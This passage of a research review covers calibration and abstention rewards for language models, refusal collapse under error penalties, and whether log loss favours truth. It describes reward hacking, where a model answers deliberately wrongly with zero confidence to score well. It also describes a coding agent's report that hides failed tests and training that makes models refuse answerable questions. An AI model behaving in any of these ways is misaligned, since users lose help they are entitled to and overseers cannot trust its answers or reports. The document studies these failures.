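The alternative design needs a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The usual choice is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, let q be its chance of being correct, and let c be the confidence the model reports. The expected reward is

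E[1 − (Y − c)²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero exactly when c = q. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.76 if it reports 60%, and 0.60 if it reports 100%. Squaring the difference between Y and c is essential, because if the penalty were the absolute difference, the model would do best by reporting 100% whenever q was above one half.

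This rule alone gives no reason to answer well. Damani and colleagues therefore added a point for correctness in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), introduced in 2025. The reward is

R = Y − (Y − c)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. RLCR scores only the confidence reported with the final answer, not the confidence a model shows while reasoning.

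He and colleagues prove that this reward is closely related to abstention. Suppose a program keeps an answer only if c is at least p, and scores each kept answer Y − p. Adding up the scores over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀ᶜ (Y − p) dp = cY − c²/2 = ½[Y − (Y − c)²]

which is half the RLCR reward. Training a model to report confidence in this way therefore amounts to training it for all thresholds at once.

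The developers of RLEC also trained their own Qwen3 models with RLCR. With every answer kept, the smaller model got 57.4% right and the larger one 64.2%, compared with 58.2% and 64.0% when the reward was for correctness alone. Learning to state confidence therefore lowered accuracy slightly or not at all. RLCR and RLEC had similar error rates at the same coverage, but RLEC could reach lower coverage and lower error. The models trained with RLCR stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.85 had the same effect as 0.9.

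Zhang and colleagues combine the two designs. Their model may abstain, and an answer's reward also includes half a Brier penalty. The penalty treats the average probability the model gave to its own tokens as its confidence. Abstaining earns more on questions where the model's other attempts mostly failed. Compared with TruthRL, this cut errors from about 20% to 14% for Llama3-8B, but correct answers fell by about the same number of points, so the gap between the percentages of right and wrong answers hardly changed. The improvement was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, where errors fell from 23% to 19% and correct answers rose slightly.

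### How a penalty can teach a model to refuse everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained with an error penalty can drift towards refusing every question, even those it could answer.

Let v be the model's leaning towards answering, so that it answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). With a penalty of λ, an answer with chance q of being right has an expected score of m = (1 + λ)q − λ. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the base model, the version they started with. If β is the weight of that penalty and v₀ the base model's leaning, the total push on v is

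σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward (the reward gradient) and the other term is the pull back to the base model. The factor σ′(v) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering rarely produces an answer that could earn a reward, and the pull that should bring it back has faded by the same factor.

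The KL penalty can't rule out total refusal either, because the penalty for refusing everything is bounded. If a base model answers 88% of questions, training it to refuse all of them gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1 nats. At a typical weight of 0.05 or less, the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question. If answering loses more than that on average, refusing everything gives a higher total reward after the penalty.

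Meanwhile, the training curve looks healthy. The average reward starts below zero, because the model loses points by answering, and rises towards zero as the model abstains more often. In the simplest version of the theory, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below the correctness threshold.
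- The questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn a limited internal signal into the decision to answer, so a push towards refusing hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Abstention is an action that the model can take during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, if each question had its own v, that v would settle at v₀ + m/β. With a small β, the model would then answer the questions worth answering and refuse the rest.

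### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation worsens the problem when answers are rare. If a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer, that answer scores +2.65 after the division if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. Because the two scores are equal in size, training favours answering whenever q is above one half.

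At a penalty of 4.5, the correct threshold is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, but the learned threshold moves to 0.5. Training then encourages answers with, say, a 60% chance of being right, which lose an average of 1.2 points each under the intended rule. This shift happens only when a typical group contains at most one answer. When answers are more common, the division changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. If the chance of being right falls between the two thresholds, training encourages answering when answers are rare and discourages it when they are common, so the model can settle at an answering rate that depends on the size of the group.

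Leaving out the division, as RLEC does, preserves the penalty but does not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues left it out of their main language-model experiments, and those models still stopped answering.

### The collapse in language models

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions. The base model's accuracy was 15–35% on four-fifths of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest. Each response had to begin with a token marking it as an answer or a refusal, so they could read the probability of answering directly.

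On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and was below 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model had not lost the knowledge, because it still got 94–97% of these questions right when forced to answer. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the probability stayed at 1.000 throughout. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the pull from the KL penalty was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

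A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. The model still refused almost everything at step 5,000, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, although the average reached only 0.65. This is consistent with the theory, which describes a very long plateau rather than a permanent trap.

Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question in training, rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence, and applying the abstention threshold only after training. If the model reports confidence c and its answer has probability q of being correct, the expected Brier reward has gradient 2(q − c) with respect to c, which does not vanish merely because c is low. On the same mixture, this method raised coverage from 47% to about 80% for the smaller model and to 98% for the larger one. However, a small added component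 read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments did not test confidence that the model writes in words, as in RLCR.

The proofs assume that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, which is not true of ordinary language models, and they leave out some common features of training software. The experiments use ordinary models, but all from one family, and on question mixtures chosen to meet the first condition. Nobody has yet tested the result on models that can phrase a refusal freely at any point in a response.

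### Why other runs did not collapse

TruthRL reduced errors without runaway refusal, which Che and colleagues consider consistent with their analysis. TruthRL's penalty is 1, which makes the correct threshold 0.5, so the distortion from group normalisation leaves it unchanged. They add that carefully chosen training questions or retrieved documents may raise accuracy enough that the first condition no longer holds. They also warn that a rising average reward over an ordinary training run can't rule out a collapse, since a collapse produces the same curve.

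The point about accuracy is more convincing for the runs with documents. Without documents, the Llama model trained to answer nearly everything got 36.7% right across TruthRL's four test sets, well below the 50% needed to break even. If the training questions were equally hard, the first condition held, yet the model trained with three reward values still answered about half the questions. It also abstained selectively, answering 55% of CRAG but 24% of the harder MuSiQue. A shared readout may constrain the model less in that set-up than in the theory.

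Other results fit the first condition better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used scores of +1, 0 and −1 on multiple-choice medical questions. Granite-3.3-2B, which got 46.8% right before training, abstained on 78% afterward. Qwen-3-4B started at 67.5% and abstained on 16%. Their starting accuracies fall on opposite sides of the 50% threshold, but the test had only about 100 questions.

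In Reinforced Hesitation, the puzzle model trained without a penalty was right about 84% of the time. With penalties of 10 and 20 for a wrong answer, a model must be right more than 91% and 95% of the time, respectively, for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this recovery as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to attempt. The rise and fall in abstention also resembles a short version of the collapse and escape that Che and colleagues describe, but neither paper tests that explanation.

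Training can also fail to produce any abstention, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a response that the model sometimes produces. On open-ended mathematics, Granite initially wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses. After Jha and colleagues trained it with scores of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for an error, it never abstained.

### How a model can game a confidence reward

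A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four of their question sets.

Adding a point for correctness helps only if the confidence penalty is not too large. Suppose the penalty has weight k, so the reward is Y − k(Y − c)². A model that tries its best and honestly reports its chance q expects

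q − kq(1 − q)

With k = 1 this equals q², which is never negative. With k = 2 it equals q(2q − 1), which is negative for any q between 0 and one half. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

The experiments partly matched this prediction. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the double penalty lowered accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some documents removed, from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of zero. Accuracy fell to almost nothing on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed on BigMath, another mathematics set. A reward that can be gamed therefore doesn't always lead to gaming, and a developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed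 the problem.

With k = 1, the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed close to its level under the correctness-only reward on all four sets. Tan and colleagues prove that with this weighting, a model never gains reward by deliberately answering wrongly. Che and colleagues want correctness to count for strictly more than confidence, and give it twice the weight in their experiments. Both positions are consistent with the formula. The expected reward q² always rises with q, but it is almost flat near zero, so a model that nearly always fails at a question gains very little from a small improvement. Extra weight on correctness increases the reward for that improvement.

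The grader can create another loophole. If a language model judges the answers and sometimes accepts vague, hedged text as correct, the reward no longer favours exactly the confidence that the model being trained actually has. Che and colleagues used a program that compared answers with references, then checked 3,600 of its decisions by hand. The program rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected some correct ones because they used a different name or a full sentence.

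## Whether a preference for compressible text favours truth

The rewards in the last section depend on someone knowing the right answers. Pretraining has no such answer key, but there is an argument that log loss favours truth anyway, because a model that learns to predict text also learns to compress it:

- A model that lowers its log loss also lowers the number of bits it takes to store the text.
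- True statements share structure, so a few rules can generate many of them.
- Errors are irregular, so each one costs extra bits.
- Training should therefore push a model towards true statements.

The link between log loss and storage is a mathematical fact, but the other steps hold only for some kinds of text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested them by training models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Some models moderately favoured correct solutions over random errors, but they mostly showed no preference when the errors followed a consistent false rule.

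### Predicting text and compressing it

A good predictor makes a good compressor, because likely continuations can be given short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. If a model gave "corrosion" a probability of 0.5, the word could be stored in one bit, while at 0.01 it would take 6.6 bits. This code length is the log loss measured in bits. Arithmetic coding can store a whole text in almost exactly the sum of these lengths.

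No model can reduce that total to zero, since a writer could finish most sentences in several ways. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a model generalises worse if it fits its training data more closely than this unpredictability allows.

The idea of preferring short descriptions is older than language models. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave sequences prior probabilities based on the length of the programs that produce them on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the statistical model that gives the data the shortest description. This became the minimum description length principle, or MDL. In its simplest form, it picks the hypothesis H that minimises

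L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data with its help.

Suppose a table lists answers to 1,000 multiplication problems. If they are all correct, we can describe the rule for multiplying once, and the answers need no extra bits. If each answer contains one of 16 equally likely errors, we need another 4 bits per answer, or 4,000 bits for the table. If every answer is instead exactly one too high, we need only add the instruction "add one", so this false table compresses almost as well as the true one.

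The result also depends on how we encode hypotheses. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the two-part version of the principle "crude" and then refines it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice of code for a neural network is largely free and in effect sets the inductive bias.

Ordinary pretraining minimises only one part of the sum, L(D | H), which is the log loss. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore has to come from the network's limited size or the way it learns. Models do seem to have such a preference. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found a general trend towards compression in models that fill in missing words, with a distinct phase of memorisation while they acquired syntax. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found that larger language models first take in information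 about their training text and then slowly discard some of it. They keep whatever helps to predict text, whether or not it is true.

### Why cheap encoding does not mean high probability

The argument also skips a step. Suppose the training text answers each problem once correctly and once wrongly, and the wrong answer is equally likely to take any of N forms. A model gives the correct answer probability q and spreads the rest evenly over the errors. Its average loss is

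−½ log q − ½ log((1 − q)/N) = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q) + ½ log N

The term ½ log N is the extra loss from irregular errors. It doesn't contain q, so the model can't reduce it by favouring the truth. The loss is lowest at q = ½, however many forms the errors take.

An ideal predictor would therefore give the truth a probability equal to its share of the text. If real models give it more, it must be because they fall short of ideal prediction, for example through their simplicity bias. We can't tell from the formula whether real models favour the truth in this way.

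### Correct answers against random errors

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one set of training texts the errors were random, so a step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. He trained models of four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, four times at each size.

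Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This test is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one. The correct answer gets the higher probability in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

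Krestnikov instead counted every error that his generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The table compares this measure with two narrower ones on the same models.

| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the training text | Pairwise comparisons won | Share against one consistent false rule |
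|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, only the largest model assigned more than half the probability to correct answers. The pairwise test shows a strong preference for correct answers at every model size, but at 86 million parameters it overstates the margin above 50% by a factor of about four.

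The smaller models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors, because weak models spread probability over answers that never appeared in training. On a related set of arithmetic problems, 3.5-million-parameter models trained only on correct solutions still gave correct solutions just 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million parameters. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for truth that doesn't show in their scores.

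A second set of training texts, in which each problem appeared either correctly or wrongly but not both, gave a similar 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference was already visible at 12 million. It was harder to find on problems that the models had not trained on, where the 86-million-parameter models scored 45.5%. The effect is modest and appears in only some set-ups.

Users can still benefit when errors are scattered. Under greedy decoding, a model that copies frequencies will print the correct answer, because no single error is as probable. This may partly explain why the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with the false rules. If the same frequency-copying model sampled its answers from its probabilities, it would be wrong half the time.

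### Correct answers against a consistent false rule

A false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so the errors are not scattered across different answers. The correct answers got slightly less than half the probability at every model size, mainly because they were a little longer, and each extra character lowers a text's probability. When Krestnikov kept only the problems whose two solutions had the same length, the correct answers' share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. A 418-million-parameter model with a newer architecture gave 49.7%.

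Frequency made much more difference. Raising the false rule's share of the training text from 50% to 60% made the smallest models prefer that rule in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer.

Consistent falsehood can therefore compress as well as truth. Suppose half the articles about Mill Bridge correctly state that nobody knows what cracked the girder, while the rest all attribute the crack to the flood. Because the false articles agree, a model can predict them from a single "fact". If they instead named twenty different causes, the model would give each one little probability. Filtering training data for scattered disagreement would miss the flood story because its articles agree, and might also miss a coherent account that goes beyond its evidence.

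One of Krestnikov's false rules doesn't fit this pattern. It added a fixed amount to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. Each problem had only one false answer, almost the same length as the true one, yet correct answers got 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. He has no tested explanation. A false rule can therefore be consistent and still do worse than the truth.

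### Two failed tests of the compression explanation

If compression caused the preference for correct answers, false systems with longer descriptions should lose more probability. Krestnikov tried two ways of lengthening them.

He first gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With N rules, recording which one was used takes log₂ N extra bits per problem. In the smallest models, going from one false rule to two raised the share of pairwise comparisons won by the correct answer from 47% to 79%. An earlier version of the paper presented this increase as its main evidence for compression. But the correct answers' share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the models had only divided the false answers' share among more answers. With ten rules, the correct answers' share fell to 38.7%.

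The other test used a single rule with a longer or shorter description. It replaced a product ab with

ab + T[|a| mod L]

where T is a fixed table of L numbers. With L = 1 the rule always adds the same number, and with L = 64 it has to store 64 of them. If longer descriptions put a false rule at a disadvantage, the correct share should rise with L. At 86 million parameters it went from 55.6% at L = 1 to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% at L = 4, 16 and 64. Comparing the correct answer with only the false one in the training text again gave a misleading rise, from 55.6% to 71.8%, because models that had not learned the table spread their probability over its entries.

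Krestnikov withdrew the claim that longer false descriptions strengthen the preference for truth. He still considers compression a possible interpretation of his results, but neither experiment supports it as the cause.

### Whether the model can predict the error

His next experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. He kept the same set of possible errors, about 17 per problem, and varied only the rule for choosing one in the training text. In one version, the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a rule that a model can learn. In another, it depended on the sum of all the numbers, which is just as deterministic, but the models never learned that rule.

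| How the training text picks the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 56.1% | 54.8% | not run | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| From one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The figures are the correct answer's share, and a model that copied frequencies would score between 50% and 51.3%. Correct answers had a small advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. The pattern held up to 3.08 billion parameters, although most results above 474 million come from two runs each.

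A share of 43% doesn't show that these models preferred falsehood. In the one-digit version at 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still almost twice as probable as the error that the digit selected. The averages imply that roughly a quarter of the probability went to that error and a third to other errors, so the models had only partly learned the pattern. They may have shifted towards the false system or just become less sure of the right answer. The versions also used different problems, so one set may have taught arithmetic better than another.

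### Wikipedia with the names changed

Krestnikov tested whether the results carried over to ordinary prose by training models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other gave each name the same replacement throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

The models favoured the true paragraph over the consistently altered one in 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so here too they did not prefer truth to consistent falsehood. With random names they favoured the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs, but this is not evidence that they prefer truth. A paragraph with eight names has so many possible false versions that a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would favour the true paragraph in nearly every pair.

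Even paragraphs with one name had 2,764 false versions on average. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on true paragraphs assigned 5.6% of the total probability to the correct version, so the better measure didn't work either. Whether models prefer truth to scattered errors in natural text therefore remains untested.

### True facts that cost too much to store

Many truths, such as people's birthdays, share no structure that a model could compress. If all 365 dates are equally likely, storing a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, whether the date is true or false. A model with too little memory can save space by dropping true facts.

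Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, work out which facts a model should drop. They assume that the frequency of the k-th most common piece of knowledge falls as k^(−1/α), where α is between 0 and 1, and that a model has C bits of capacity. If the model uses its capacity as well as possible, the avoidable loss from the k-th piece is proportional to

min{k^(−1/α), C^(−1/α)}

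up to constant factors. For common knowledge this is a small, roughly equal loss. Beyond a rank that grows with C, the loss is proportional to how often the knowledge comes up, as if the model had learned nothing about it.

In their experiments with made-up facts about individuals, models of different sizes learned the facts in order of frequency. Each size had a frequency threshold below which models failed to learn facts and hallucinated instead, even if the facts had appeared many times in training. Kalai and colleagues' theorem concerns facts seen once in training, but this failure can affect any fact that is rare relative to the model's capacity.

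*The Cost of Compression* (2026) considers a memory of limited size and questions whose answers have no pattern. It proves a lower bound on errors that combines two separate sources, poor recall of facts the model has seen and guesses about those it hasn't. The paper presents this as one mechanism of hallucination, not a complete theory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives a related limit for a memory used to check whether an item belongs to a stored set, where saving space also causes factual errors.

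### When it pays to track truth

Distinguishing true statements from false ones can help a model compress text if falsehoods tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a collection of news articles in which people had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

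They then trained small models on pairs of statements, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. With probability ρ both statements were true, and otherwise both had random endings. A model that works out from the first statement which case applies can predict the second one better. With many possible endings, this saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per pair, which reaches a maximum of one bit when half the pairs are true. The models first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones.

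But they used that signal to predict both true and false text. They became more confident in the true ending of the second statement when the first was true, and less confident in it when the first was false. After text claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can lower its loss by giving "the Earth is flat" a higher probability. Log loss can therefore train a model to recognise false text and continue it with more false text.

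### Compression and the order of evidence

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, link hallucination to compression through the order of a model's input. They study yes-or-no judgements about passages whose order shouldn't matter. A model may encode the answers efficiently on average over all orders and still do badly on the order it gets. On 3,059 questions, shuffling the passages changed the probabilities that Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to their answers, and the changes grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages.

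Another experiment kept the number of passages at four and varied how many supported the answer. Going from no supporting passages to three reduced hallucinations by 17.6 percentage points and raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 points. This is good evidence that relevant passages help, but most other theories of hallucination would predict the same.

Chlon and colleagues also propose a rule for when a model should answer, which compares an "information budget" with the amount of information needed for a target reliability, such as 95%. On 528 new questions, a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B following this rule abstained on 24% and had a hallucination rate of at most 0.7% by the paper's measure. Only 80.5% of its answers were correct, so the 0.7% isn't an ordinary error rate.

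The test also used the correct answers to calculate the budget, which was the average of −ln q over several orders, where q is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If q is 0.10 in every order, the budget is 2.30, which exceeds the 1.99 needed for 95% reliability. Under the rule the model should then answer, even though it assigns the correct answer a probability of only 10%. The rule is meant for tasks with an outside check, such as a database or a test that runs code. The paper hasn't shown that the rule can predict hallucinations without such a check.

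### Adding a compression term to training

Log loss doesn't count the bits needed to describe the model, so some researchers have added them. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Their training score is the full MDL sum. They write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode it, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1,117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number.

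The researchers started with networks that already solved six artificial languages perfectly, including matched brackets and a tiny fragment of English, then altered them through random changes and selection. On the English fragment, the final loss was 2% above the best possible for networks with a minimum description length (MDL) term, 13–21% above it for those with the usual penalties on large weights, and 39% above it for those with no penalty. The MDL term therefore preserved good rules that ordinary training damaged.

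Standard training follows the slope of the loss, so it can't use this score, which is a count of bits and has no slope. Shaw and colleagues built a smooth version for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In their version, weights have a shorter description if they cluster around a few values. The team tested it on the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

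| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Log loss plus description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand to a simple solution | Log loss plus description length | 870 | 100% |

All three models were perfect on the training strings. The new objective strongly favoured the simple solution, which was also the one that worked on longer strings, but training from random weights didn't reach it. In a smaller test, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the clusters of weight values merging into one.

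Neither team trained on text containing false statements. Sentences in the artificial languages only had to be grammatical, and every label in the odd-or-even task was correct. These experiments support using a description-length term to learn a rule that generalises, but if the training text follows a simple false rule, the same term would also make that rule easier to keep.

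## Narrative overreach: coherent accounts that exceed their evidence

Krestnikov's models mostly showed no preference for the truth over a false rule that they could apply consistently. Narrative overreach raises the same problem for whole accounts, because a story can be coherent and still go beyond its evidence.

### What makes an account overreach

An account can claim too much about causes, motives, generality or completeness. For Mill Bridge, the unsupported claims might be:

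- **Cause:** the flood cracked the girder, although the laboratory could not tell.
- **Motive:** the council closed the bridge to avoid a lawsuit, although its order mentions only the crack.
- **Generality:** floods crack girder bridges, on the evidence of one bridge.
- **Completeness:** the bridge has only one crack, although the inspector examined half of the girders.

The definition of hallucination that Liu and colleagues proposed covers the claims an output contains. For overreach, we also need the claims that a reader will take from it. Let I(A) be everything that account A states or leads an ordinary reader to believe, and let E be the evidence. The account overreaches if

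there is a claim c in I(A) with confidence_A(c) > P(c | E)

where confidence_A(c) is how confidently the account presents the claim. Neither side is easy to measure, since one depends on readers and the other on a judgement about the evidence.

Under this definition, an account can overreach even when each step sounds reasonable. Suppose a story has three steps: the flood weakened the girder, an inspector missed the damage, and the council then delayed repairs to save money. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. Adding a detail can only lower that probability or leave it unchanged, though it may make the story more satisfying.

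A claim can overreach even if it turns out to be true. For example, the model might state without adequate evidence that the flood cracked the girder, and a second laboratory might later confirm it. An evaluator who checks only truth would give the claim full marks.

An account can offer a hypothesis without overreaching if it expresses as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants. For example, it could say, "The flood may have cracked the girder, but the laboratory could not establish the cause." But the word "may" isn't always enough. If the documents supported corrosion and an overloaded lorry as strongly as the flood, an account that mentioned only the flood would still lead readers to favour that explanation.

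Fiction doesn't overreach either, because it doesn't present its events as fact. The same paragraph could mislead the council in a briefing but be harmless in a short story.

The hardest case is a report that omits a failure. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I updated the payment module and added twelve tests." Both statements are true, but nine of the tests failed. Most readers will conclude that the module works, so the report overreaches by the definition above.

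### Why a mentioned detail usually matters

One proposed cause of overreach is how people choose details when they write. Anton Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded gun on stage if nobody was going to fire it, and writers of reports and histories likewise leave out most of what doesn't matter. A model trained on their text can therefore learn that whatever a text mentions is probably important.

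Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose one in ten of the circumstances around an event has any bearing on it, and that writers mention 90% of the relevant circumstances but only 5% of the irrelevant ones. The share of mentioned details that matter is then

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 2/3

In a complete log of the same event, the share is still one in ten. The Mill Bridge river log includes the water level because it records the level every day. A model that treats that entry like a sentence in a novel will predict that the high water caused something.

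Training text also includes logs and other records that nobody has edited for relevance, and a model can lower its log loss by learning to treat them differently from edited text. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some overreach, but no estimate of how much. To measure the effect, researchers could add irrelevant details to a set of documents and count how often a model's account gives those details a role.

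### Whether hallucinated replies read more like stories

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to connect hallucination with storytelling. To measure "narrativity", or how much a text resembles a story, the researchers trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories. They used the classifier's probability for "story" as a score from 0 to 1, and scored replies from three dialogue datasets labelled for hallucination.

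| Collection | Source of the replies | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (hallucinated replies) | 0.655 | none | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies had the highest average in all three collections. They exceeded truthful replies by about half a standard deviation in FaithDial and BEGIN, but by only about a tenth in HaluEval. Only HaluEval has hallucinations from a modern chatbot, so the evidence is weakest for the systems of most interest. In FaithDial, the truthful group also included replies that annotators had called generic or uncooperative. Such replies leave little room for a story, which may explain part of the gap.

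Sui and colleagues also used a separate model to score the dialogues for coherence. More story-like replies tended to be more coherent, but narrativity hardly helped to predict coherence (the regression had a pseudo R² of 0.004).

Sui and colleagues saw value in language models' hallucinations, which they preferred to call confabulations. People also fill gaps in what they know with plausible stories, and use stories to understand events, persuade others and cope with illness. The researchers argued that trying to remove every confabulation could damage a model's ability to tell a coherent story. They suggested that confabulation might help with creative writing, designing new proteins and drawing legal analogies, but acknowledged that they had not tested whether users benefit.

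Research cited in *Confabulation* suggests that people find stories more convincing than structured arguments, so readers of a factual report may believe an unsupported story more readily than a careful account. The narrativity score can't be used to identify unsupported stories, because it measures only style. A well-documented history of how a flood cracked a girder could score as highly as an invented one.

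### Scientific summaries that broaden the findings

Overreach is easier to measure in summaries because researchers can compare each summary with its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles the models had summarized.

They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

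- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It gave results in the present tense, which extends them beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that a vein procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

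The table gives results for the newer models on 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The last two columns show results for the simple request for a summary.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple request | Generalised conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrow conclusions broadened (of 80) | Broad conclusions narrowed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 | 71 | 2 |
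| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 | 14 | 3 |

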